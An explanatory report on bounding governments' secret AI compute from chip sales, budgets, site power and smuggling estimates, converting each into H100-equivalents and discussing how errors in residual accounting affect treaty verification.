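# Bounding classified AI compute from chip shipments, defense budgets and site power

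## What is being limited, and in what units

Classified AI compute is the computing capacity for artificial intelligence that a government can use in secret. It consists of AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Intelligence agencies, armed forces and weapons laboratories have long run large computing centers without disclosing what is in them, so outsiders cannot count the chips directly. But a handful of companies design accelerators and report revenue from them, and the money to buy them comes out of a budget. The chips also need a great deal of electricity, almost all of which becomes heat that has to be removed from the building. Revenue, budgets, electricity use and heat each set an upper limit on the number of chips.

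Governments used to own much of the publicly known AI hardware. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, with 27,648 accelerators. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) tracked some 500 systems and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. The dataset comes from public records and covers perhaps 10–20% of world capacity, so it shows only that publicly known government systems hold a smaller share, and it does not limit how much secret computing there could be.

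Outside analysts and treaty verifiers both want a firmer number, and they need an upper bound more than a best estimate. An outside analyst works from public sources (company accounts, budget documents, building permits, commercial satellite images) and studies a state that does not cooperate and may try to mislead. The analyst typically wants to know whether a government could be secretly training a model that rivals the best commercial ones. A treaty verifier works for an international agreement that restricts AI compute, and has whatever access the parties have granted, such as declarations of stocks or site visits. The verifier has the narrower task of determining whether undeclared compute could be large enough to matter under the agreement.

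### Limits, estimates and detections

An upper limit is a value that the true quantity does not exceed, stated with a level of confidence. An example is the claim that a country's secret sites hold at most 300,000 accelerators, with 95% confidence. This claim is false if the real number is 310,000, and true but not very useful if the real number is 20,000. A best estimate should instead be close to the true value, and too high about as often as it is too low.

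To estimate the number of chips, an analyst uses the most likely value for each unknown, whereas to set a limit, the analyst uses the value that allows the most chips, within reason. If a calculation multiplies four unknowns together, and the cautious value of each is 1.5 times the likely one, the limit will be about five times the estimate. Readers who mistake such a limit for an estimate will believe in a secret program several times larger than the evidence supports. Those who make the opposite mistake will feel safe too early.

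Detecting a particular site shows that the state has at least the compute installed there. Adding up every known site still gives only a lower limit, because nobody knows how many sites remain undiscovered. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI keeps a database of large AI data centers, most of them commercial and many of them announced by their owners. It estimates that the database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. If careful searchers miss around half of the compute that companies operate more or less openly, failing to find a secret site is weak evidence that none exists. An upper limit can be set without finding any sites. If a country could have obtained at most 50,000 chips from all sources, that limit holds wherever the chips are.

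### Owned, located, available

The question "How much AI compute does the government have in secret?" can refer to any of three stocks of chips, and a limit on one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Chips the state owns include those in open scientific machines like Summit, but not those that a contractor or cloud company owns and operates on the state's behalf.

Chips located at secret sites include every chip physically there, whoever owns it. A classified cloud region is a difficult case because a company owns the data centers, but a government has approved them to hold its secret data. A limit on state purchases would miss the chips there. A limit based on the electricity supply of government compounds would also miss them, unless the analyst knew to include the company's buildings.

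Chips available for secret work are the broadest stock and the hardest to measure. They include state-owned chips and classified cloud regions, but also ordinary commercial capacity that the government rents under a secret contract or could requisition in an emergency. Commercial AI companies already rent capacity from each other openly. SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), describes an agreement under which Anthropic, a competing AI company, pays $1.25 billion a month to run its models at SpaceX's Colossus data centers. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns. Pilz and colleagues also warn that a supercomputer's location does not establish who uses it, since many systems are open to remote customers.

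Evidence about purchases helps estimate how many chips a government owns, while evidence about power and cooling helps estimate how many are at a given site. How many chips it can use also depends partly on contracts and law, which satellite images don't show. A limit of 50,000 chips at secret sites could be correct and still mislead if the same government had rented 200,000 more in an ordinary data center. Any limit therefore has to come with a statement of whether it covers the chips a government owns, those at particular sites, or those available to it.

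### The units

Accelerators differ too much for a plain count to be meaningful, so the usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. One H100e is the peak 8-bit performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that was standard for training large models in 2023 and 2024, or 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. In 8-bit arithmetic, the chip stores each number using eight binary digits. Using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch AI chose the 8-bit figure because, to its knowledge, most of the largest training runs now use that format.

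IT power is the electrical power that a site's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is total facility power divided by IT power, so a site with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.3 needs 130 MW. Companies publish average PUE, which is the facility's total energy use over a period divided by the energy its IT equipment used. Sizing a site requires peak PUE, which is total capacity divided by IT capacity. Peak PUE is slightly higher because cooling equipment draws the most power on hot days.

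### From chips, megawatts and dollars to H100e

The conversion from chips needs only a count and a data sheet:

H100e = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI's cluster dataset lists a planned cluster with 150,000 of the GPUs from Nvidia's GB200 systems at about 380,000 H100e, or roughly 2.5 per GPU. Two ambiguities can each change such a conversion by a factor of two. First, Nvidia's data sheets normally quote speed "with sparsity", a mode that skips zeros and doubles the stated figure, though most AI work cannot use it. Second, GB200 is strictly the name of a module with two GPUs, but people in the industry who write "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Someone making an estimate would use the usual meaning, but someone setting an upper limit without further information has to allow for 100,000 GPUs.

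To get from megawatts to chips, the analyst divides IT power by everything a chip needs around it:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the processors, memory and networking that share a server with the accelerators. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74. Such an accelerator that draws 1 kW by itself therefore needs 1.74 kW of IT power, and 100 MW supports about 57,000 of them. The previous formula then converts that count to H100e.

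Often the analyst knows only total facility power and must first divide it by PUE. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. Those values are sensible for an estimate, but a limit requires the lowest PUE the site could plausibly have, since a more efficient site leaves more power for chips. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centers in 2025, so 1.4 would be a risky assumption for a well-funded government. No site can go below 1, and using 1 raises the limit by only 40% over the one that a PUE of 1.4 would give.

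Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion buys servers and networking and $12 billion buys land, buildings and utilities. Dividing a budget by $38 million therefore gives megawatts, which can then be converted to H100e. The cost estimate changes over time, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put it at $44 billion. If a government running a secret program already has a building with power and cooling, it can spend its whole budget on servers and networking, so the safe divisor for an upper limit is $26 million per megawatt, which allows 46% more chips for the same money.

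### A worked example: Google's Omaha site

Numbers from a real site show how far these conversions can move. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a page in the data center database, describes a Google campus in Nebraska with three buildings in operation and two more expected by 2028. As of September 2026 the site held an estimated 199,000 H100e on 237 MW of IT power, at a capital cost of $9.0 billion. The projection for the third quarter of 2028 is 904,000 H100e on 395 MW, at $15.0 billion. Dividing through gives the rates per H100e:

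| | H100e | IT power | kW per H100e | Dollars per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, September 2026 | 199,000 | 237 MW | 1.19 | 45,200 |
| Whole site, 2028 (projected) | 904,000 | 395 MW | 0.44 | 16,600 |
| Building 1, April 2024 | 40,000 | 79 MW | 1.98 | 75,000 |
| Building 2, November 2024 | 48,000 | 79 MW | 1.65 | 62,500 |
| Building 3, June 2026 | 111,000 | 79 MW | 0.71 | 27,000 |
| Building 4, January 2028 (projected) | 304,000 | 79 MW | 0.26 | 9,900 |
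| Building 5, July 2028 (projected) | 401,000 | 79 MW | 0.20 | 7,500 |

Across the whole site, the power per H100e falls by a factor of 2.7 in about two years. Every building has the same 79 MW, so the change comes entirely from the generation of chips inside. The dollar column falls by the same factor because Epoch AI multiplies IT power by a fixed cost per watt, whatever the hardware. It therefore doesn't independently confirm the fall in power.

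The site averages understate the problem because the 2028 average still includes the old chips in Buildings 1 to 3. The gap between single buildings is tenfold, from 40,000 H100e in the one that opened in April 2024 to about 400,000 in the one projected for July 2028. The 2028 figure deserves some skepticism because it depends on chips that Google has yet to install. Pilz and colleagues found that performance per watt in leading supercomputers grew 1.34 times a year between 2019 and 2025. At that rate, the gain from April 2024 to July 2028 would be only 3.5 times. Building 1 was also a weak starting point compared with Colossus, the leading system of March 2025, which had 200,000 H100-class chips on about 300 MW, or 1.5 kW each. Even so, the direction is clear enough, and a limit has to allow for the faster of the two rates.

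A limit in H100e for a secret site therefore needs a date. An analyst may learn that a compound has 79 MW of IT power but not when its owner last replaced the machines. The cautious assumption is that the owner has refitted the whole site with the most efficient chips on sale. Under that assumption, the limit in H100e rises as more efficient chips go on sale, even though the limit in megawatts can stay the same for years.

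Omaha also shows how far a limit can sit above an estimate. Epoch AI inferred the 237 MW mainly from the cooling towers outside the buildings, and reckons that 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the rest are evenly split between too high and too low, 332 MW is an upper limit at 90% confidence. An analyst who did not know what the older buildings contain, and so applied Building 3's rate of 0.71 kW per H100e to the whole campus, would get a limit of about 470,000 H100e, against a best estimate of 199,000. Strictly, the limit should be higher still, because Building 3's rate reflects the mix of chips that Google was probably installing at the time, and a buyer who took only the best chip in that mix would get more H100e from the same power.

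### Machines that do other work

Secret computing centers do more than AI. Agencies that break codes and laboratories that simulate nuclear weapons run large numbers of ordinary processors, which also draw power and cost money. Epoch AI's figures for commercial sites count only AI chips, which leaves out relatively little at a campus built for AI. At a secret site, counting only AI chips could leave out most of the machines, and nobody outside knows the proportion.

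An upper limit doesn't require knowing how much of a site's power feeds accelerators, because assuming that all of it does can only overstate the compute. A compound with 60 MW of IT power would hold about 84,000 H100e if all of it fed accelerators as efficient as those in Omaha's Building 3. If half fed ordinary processors, the true figure would be around 42,000, and 84,000 would still be a valid ceiling. Subtracting a share for code-breaking would tighten the limit, but without evidence for that share, the result would be an estimate that could be too low. The line between the two kinds of machine is also blurry, since Summit was a computer for scientific research and its performance came from accelerators.

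The same reasoning applies to money. An analyst who treats an entire secret computing budget as spending on AI servers will overstate the number of accelerators, perhaps badly.

### What a given capacity could train

A figure like 100,000 H100e means little to most readers until it turns into something a government could do with it. In September 2024 that was the capacity of the largest AI data center in the world, according to Epoch AI. To convert capacity into a training run, the process that produces an AI model, multiply it by time and by utilization, the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually sustain:

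Operations = H100e × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization × seconds

Running 100,000 H100e for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 35% utilization gives about 6 × 10²⁶ operations. The 35% is an assumption. A strict ceiling would use 100%, which no real training run achieves, and give 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations.

The conversion also depends on number format. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, made a similar conversion using 16-bit performance, to match how OpenAI trained GPT-4. An H100 is half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so the same 100 days would yield 3 × 10²⁶. The drop can be larger on newer chips. Nvidia's Rubin generation is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so 100,000 H100e of Rubin chips would do less 16-bit training than 100,000 actual H100s. The 8-bit figure is the safest one to use for a limit.

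The figure of 6 × 10²⁶ operations is slightly above that of the largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, xAI's Grok 4, which was released in 2025 and used about 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI cautions that xAI's underlying statements are vague. Little is public about runs in 2026 because developers usually keep these figures from competitors. On December 4, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, used less than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, adds that some of them used considerably less. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10²⁶.

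So 100,000 H100e running for 100 days could match or exceed any training run with a public estimate. At the same 35% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days needs only about 17,000 H100e in 8-bit arithmetic or 33,000 in 16-bit. At Building 3's power per H100e, that is 12 to 24 MW of IT power, less than a third of one building in Omaha.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for proposals that rely on verifying compute. Its example was Plan A, which would make advances in training methods public on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 17,000 H100e is large enough, there are many more clusters to watch. In reply, Vladimir Nesov argued that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. Nesov supposed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations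 in 16-bit arithmetic and that better methods have since cut the requirement to a third, so matching that model would still take 10²⁶ operations. Nesov also guessed that Anthropic's next and larger model would need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations.

Those are one forecaster's guesses, but they suggest roughly how tight a limit has to be. A state with 100,000 H100e would need about 500 days for the larger run in 16-bit arithmetic, so a limit at that level would come close to ruling out a secret program that keeps pace with the leading companies. To also rule out a secret copy of Fable 5.0, the limit would have to be about 30,000 H100e, and it would have to fall further as training methods improve.

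## What chip sales records can rule out

Only a few companies design accelerators in large numbers, and most of them publish accounts. An analyst can use those accounts to estimate how many accelerators exist, subtract every chip that has a known owner, and treat the remainder as the most that unknown owners could hold:

Residual = total chips sold − chips attributed to known owners

The difficulty with this method is precision. The world's stock of AI accelerators was about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. A limit of 100,000 H100e would come close to ruling out a secret program that keeps pace with the leading companies, but setting that limit would require accounting for the world's stock to within half a percent.

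### Estimating total sales

Nvidia sells most of the world's accelerators and reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. That revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. To turn it into chips, Epoch AI takes off 1–5% for software and cloud services, divides the rest among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and applies a price to each model:

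Chips of one model = hardware revenue × that model's share ÷ average price per chip

Epoch AI takes the prices mostly from press reports and analysts. It uses $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 bought in 2024, and $33,000 to $42,000 for each GPU in a GB200 system. It estimates that Nvidia earned about $126 billion from its Hopper generation (the H100 and the similar H200), excluding the versions made for China. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each and 5 million at $25,000, so an upper limit on the number of chips sold has to use the lower price.

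Epoch AI's model can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs and 3 million GPUs of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total of 6.84 million chips is close to the disclosed 7 million, but a Blackwell GPU is worth about 2.5 H100e, so the model's total in H100e is about 7% too low. An upper limit based on the model could therefore also be too low.

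Google designs its TPUs but buys them from the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates their number from Broadcom's accounts. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was about $20 billion in 2025. Custom accelerators made up about 65% of that, and Google bought around 90% of those, or roughly $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price per chip from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. The newest TPU of 2025 cost about $5,000 to make, so at a 60% margin Google paid around $12,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

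AMD reports revenue from its AI chips together with revenue from its server processors. It disclosed more than $5 billion in AI chip revenue for 2024, but for 2025 Epoch AI has to estimate the AI chips' share, with ranges as wide as 25–40% for a single quarter. Epoch AI also derives a price of $6,000 to $7,500 for the MI300A chip from the cost of El Capitan, a US government supercomputer with about 44,500 of them. Commercial buyers paid $10,000 to $15,000 for the related MI300X. If governments often pay less than companies, a model that assumes commercial prices will undercount government chips.

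Epoch AI's largest known error was in its estimate of Amazon's chips. In January 2026, it used satellite images of data centers and analysts' reports to estimate that Amazon had 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon disclosed a figure of 1.4 million, which Epoch AI now uses. Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, and instead combines outside analysts' estimates.

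Most of these inputs are ranges, so Epoch AI runs Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat the calculation thousands of times with values drawn at random from each range. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of the 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. Intervals for totals over many chips and quarters should be narrower than that, as long as the errors aren't all in the same direction.

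The chip designers that Epoch AI covers sold more than 10 million H100e in 2025, bringing their total since 2022 to about 20 million. These totals go out of date quickly because the compute sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that rate holds throughout 2026, the designers will sell around 25 million H100e that year, and the total will reach roughly 45 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone at 2 million H100e.

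### Assigning the chips to owners

Nvidia tells investors that about half of its data center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and checks the result against what the companies spend on equipment. For 2025 it assigns about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta, 9% each to Amazon and Google, and 7–8% to Oracle. These five companies, known as hyperscalers, pay less per chip than other buyers. If they get a discount d and make up a share h of the market, each dollar they spend buys (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d) times as many chips as the average price implies. With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, they get 3–6% more chips per dollar.

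The estimates for two other companies are firmer. Epoch AI estimates that xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 550,000 H100e at the end of 2025, based on the capacity of its Colossus sites. CoreWeave, the largest of the neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI chips), has disclosed both GPU numbers and megawatts to investors. Epoch AI estimates its stock at 852,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 811,000 to 866,000, including chips that CoreWeave had bought but not yet installed.

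The evidence for AMD is more limited. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Meta bought about half of AMD's MI300X chips, Microsoft 30% and Oracle a little over 10%. Epoch AI applies the same shares to 2025, but uses a range of 30% to 60% for Meta.

Epoch AI assigns every TPU sold through 2025 to Google, every Trainium chip to Amazon, and every Huawei chip to a category called China, which covers all Chinese buyers. Because this is a rule rather than an estimate, the number of chips attributed always equals the number sold, and these chips add nothing to the residual. The 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that Epoch AI wrongly counted had no effect on the residual because they raised the numbers sold and attributed equally. The rule for Google no longer applies, though, because Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10–20% of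 2026 TPU production if forecasts hold.

Most of the compute without a named owner is Nvidia hardware, and it amounts to roughly a quarter of all Nvidia compute. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may hold most of it. Tesla has reported 120,000 H100e. Nvidia also sells to what it calls "sovereign AI" projects, which national governments promote and companies usually own. These projects supplied 15% of its data center revenue in 2025. If a government secretly bought ordinary Nvidia chips, they would be part of the compute without a named owner, unless a named company held them on the government's behalf.

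### A limit of about a million

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate an upper limit on hidden compute under an international agreement. They attribute 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to named companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million are with other owners. They judge that investigators could likely trace much of this remainder too, leaving "on the order of a million" chips unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate bound on the largest hidden cluster.

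The paper gives its figure for all of China in chips, but the unit has to be H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei alone produced about 1.25 million physical chips in 2024 and 2025, which already exceeds that figure. In H100e, Huawei's chips come to about 710,000 and China's legal purchases from Nvidia to about 400,000, for a total of 1.11 million. Because the unit is H100e, a million unaccounted-for H100e could be as few as 400,000 Blackwell GPUs.

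The attributed total of 15.7 million H100e can be reconstructed in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held around 71% of global AI compute in late 2025, or 14.3 million H100e, and adding xAI and CoreWeave brings the total to 15.7 million. Since this already includes CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, any further tracing has to find the owners of several million H100e among much smaller companies.

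Koopmanschap and Barten give no source, list of owners or range for that last step. Epoch AI's material allows a partial test. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so those 15 should hold less than about 850,000 H100e. Subtracting all 850,000 and Tesla's 120,000 from the 3.36 million still leaves about 2.4 million. Asian neoclouds, universities and ordinary companies must own a good part of the rest, but nobody has published a count.

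A million is therefore a reasonable guess at how many H100e a determined investigation would leave untraced. It is not an upper limit, because it has no confidence level and assumes tracing that has not yet been done. The same data give a safer limit of 3.36 million H100e outside China. A limit for the Chinese government must also include the 1.12 million listed under "China", because that label does not identify an owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Sales records alone could not rule out a hidden stock nearly twice that size.

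### How errors grow in a residual

Even 3.36 million is softer than it looks, because a residual is a small difference between two large numbers. A 10% error in the 15.7 million is 1.57 million, which moves the 4.5 million residual by 35%. In general, with everything else held fixed:

Relative error in residual = relative error in attributed chips × (attributed chips ÷ residual)

The multiplier here is 3.5, and it rises as investigators trace more chips. Once they have attributed 19.2 million and only a million remain, the multiplier is 19, and a 10% error in the attributed chips is nearly twice the residual. Tracing more owners lowers the central estimate of the residual, but it lowers the uncertainty only if the new counts are very accurate. An analyst would need to know the attributed total to within 0.5% to reduce the uncertainty to 100,000 H100e. CoreWeave's count is among the best available,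 but its interval still reaches 5% below the median.

Errors in the total and in the attributed chips also tend to move together. Epoch AI calculates the hyperscalers' Nvidia chips as a share of all Nvidia chips. If Nvidia's real prices were lower than assumed, both numbers rise, and much of the error cancels in the subtraction. The standard formula for the uncertainty of a difference captures this:

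σ²(residual) = σ²(total) + σ²(attributed) − 2ρ × σ(total) × σ(attributed)

Here σ is the standard error of each quantity and ρ is the correlation between the errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for errors that move in exact proportion. If the total and the number of attributed chips each have a standard error of 10%, the standard error of the 4.5 million residual is 2.6 million with no correlation, 1.2 million with a correlation of 0.8, and 450,000 with perfect correlation.

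Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that two owners' intervals can overlap even when there is little doubt which has more Nvidia compute, because both intervals include the same uncertainty about Nvidia's total. Subtracting published intervals leads to a similar mistake. With a margin of 10% either way, subtracting the low end of the attributed chips from the high end of the total would give a limit of 8.1 million. A better method is to calculate the residual in each simulation run and take the 95th percentile, which Epoch AI's public code makes possible.

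Correlation does not protect against errors in the shares themselves. If 5% of the world's compute belongs to someone other than the assumed owner, the residual changes by a million H100e while the total stays the same. An error that large is plausible. In most quarters Nvidia has given a percentage for "large cloud service providers", and Epoch AI assumes that this excludes Meta, which does not rent computing to the public. If Nvidia included Meta, the hyperscalers' share for those quarters would be closer to 50% than 60%, and the difference would belong in the residual.

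### Owners and locations

Tracing a chip to Microsoft does not reveal which building it is in. Epoch AI's data center database, the best public measure of how much compute has been located, covers about 46% of the world's total. That figure is uncertain, so the database could be missing anywhere from roughly 20% to 70%. By contrast, only 22% of the compute in Koopmanschap and Barten's count lacked a named corporate owner. The database's coverage also changes fast. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported roughly 27% in July, and Koopmanschap and Barten used 15%.

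Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so the missing compute need not be secret. It says the many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Even one site just under 100 MW is large enough to matter for a limit, because with chips as efficient as those in Building 3 at Omaha, it would hold about 140,000 H100e.

Sales records can limit how many chips unknown parties own, but not how many chips known companies hold or rent out for secret work. OpenAI, for example, owns very little of the 1.7 million H100e it uses, so an ownership table lists nearly all of it under Microsoft, Oracle and other suppliers. Compute rented by a secret customer would also be listed under its supplier.

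Customs records locate chips less precisely. Epoch AI used them, along with estimates of domestic production, to calculate that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving some 18% for all other countries. If a state imports few chips, its share of that 18% could set a far tighter limit on its classified compute than the worldwide residual does, regardless of who owns the chips. That limit would hold only if the chips stayed where importers declared them.

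### Resellers and unsold stock

This accounting misses some chips. The limit is looser but still valid if those chips stay in the residual, or if an analyst can put a maximum on their number and add it. But the true number can exceed the limit unnoticed if the chips were never counted as sold or were attributed to the wrong owner.

Nvidia often sells to companies that assemble servers, such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro, rather than to the final user. It books the revenue when it delivers to the assembler, so its sales total includes these chips from that point. The final users are less certain, because Nvidia estimates its indirect customers' purchases from order information, product specifications and other data. For example, it estimated that 76% of its data center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan ultimately came from buyers in the United States and Europe.

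A chip that passes from an assembler to an obscure buyer normally stays in the residual, so the limit still holds. The limit could be wrong if Nvidia or Epoch AI credits a chip to a hyperscaler and it ends up elsewhere, or if a hyperscaler buys a chip and later resells it. The sales data would not reveal either case. Hyperscalers need all the chips they can get, so large-scale resale is unlikely for now, but it may become more common as they retire older hardware.

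Counting unsold stock would raise the limit. Nvidia held inventory worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI leaves out of its totals. If all of it were finished Blackwell GPUs at about $40,000 each, it would come to 525,000 GPUs, or 1.3 million H100e. The number could be higher, because companies usually value inventory at cost, and Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to make. But much of the inventory is probably parts and unfinished products, and finished chips enter the sales total once Nvidia delivers them. Buyers can take weeks or months to install delivered chips, so a limit based on deliveries overstates what is running on a given day, which is safe for an upper limit.

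### Smuggling into China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved many there anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e reached China illegally through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two models that start from opposite ends of the trade.

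The diversion model starts with cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains, which Epoch AI collected from indictments and press investigations. The cases add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for most of that total. US prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting up to $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100e, through a front company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but when Nvidia inventoried Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only 86,000. Epoch AI discounts the cases for false or overstated allegations and for chips that never reached China, then divides by the fraction of smuggling that it thinks has been uncovered. The result is 530,000 H100e, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

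That result depends mainly on the detection rate, and the evidence for the rate is weak. Epoch AI's median estimate of 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%, draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10%, ten chips were smuggled for every one reported.

The resale model is based on sales inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers advertise. It multiplies the number of dealers by the chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published less about them. Its range for sales per dealer is about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, with a higher ceiling for the months in 2025 when the US also banned the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. Epoch AI then scales up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The resulting estimate is 700,000 H100e,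 with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Much of the resale model comes from Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended their work to 2025 and estimated a cumulative 452,000 H100e, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. The three estimates agree fairly well, but the later two borrow from the first, so they are not independent. Epoch AI's is higher in H100e mainly because it assumes more of the smuggled chips were recent models.

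Epoch AI's combined interval may be too narrow for setting an upper limit. Epoch averages random draws from its two models, which narrows the range even though the models share some cases. The top of the resale model's range, 2.3 million, is a more cautious ceiling than the combined interval's 1.6 million.

Smuggling invalidates any upper limit on China's compute that counts only legal imports and domestic production. It does not change the worldwide residual, because every smuggled chip was first sold to someone. Epoch AI assumes that the hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI did not supply the smugglers. If that is right, all of the smuggled chips are in the residual, the 3.36 million H100e with other owners, and no more than that amount could have been smuggled.

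### Chinese-made chips

Analysts disagree about how many accelerators China makes. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 chips, though it may have counted only those made entirely within China. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, and the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis about 805,000. Epoch AI estimates 800,000, equal to 530,000 H100e (90% interval 450,000 to 620,000). Its estimate for 2024 is 180,000 H100e (130,000 to 240,000).

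Cambricon, a smaller designer, is listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange and publishes more. Epoch AI estimates from Cambricon's annual report that it sold about 25,000 AI chips in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025, each with roughly a quarter of the computing power of an H100. Cambricon reportedly aims to make 500,000 in 2026.

Few buyers are public. One customer, which observers believe to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, supplied 79% of Cambricon's revenue in 2024, and Epoch AI does not try to divide Huawei's chips among customers at all. A cautious limit on the Chinese government therefore has to include every accelerator in the country:

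| Source of China's chips, to end of 2025 | Central estimate (H100e) | High value (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Huawei | 710,000 | 860,000 |
| Cambricon | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 660,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Total | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

The high value for Nvidia applies Epoch AI's typical factor of 1.5, and the one for Cambricon uses a higher figure for the chip's speed. Adding four high values probably overstates the total, since all four are unlikely to be right at once, but using 2.3 million for smuggling would raise the total to 3.8 million. Either total is more than 30 times the 100,000 H100e limit that would be informative, and Chinese companies certainly use most of these chips themselves.

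ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes a similar count of chips from every source, and announces a companion estimate that works backward from the compute needed to train and run China's AI models. The second approach can test whether the total is plausible, but it can't reveal a secret stock of chips because nobody outside a secret program knows what models it trains.

When some buyers are unknown, the upper limit on classified compute is higher but still valid, as long as the production figures are complete. If analysts missed some production, the true total could be above the limit. This risk is greater for Huawei's figures than for Nvidia's, because Epoch AI takes Huawei's from analysts and the press and has no revenue model to check them against.

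### Chips made for governments

An agency could also commission its own accelerator and pay a factory to make it. No vendor would report a sale, so the chip would appear in neither the total nor the residual. The limit would then be invalid, and there seems to be no public estimate of how many such chips exist.

Epoch AI estimates that the chips it leaves out, including Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips and those of startups such as Cerebras, likely make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Ten percent would be about 2.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than twice the hidden stock that Koopmanschap and Barten allow. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on the assumption that a chip made on the scale of AMD's or Amazon's would have attracted attention. This makes sense for a company looking for customers, but not for an agency that wants to keep its chip secret.

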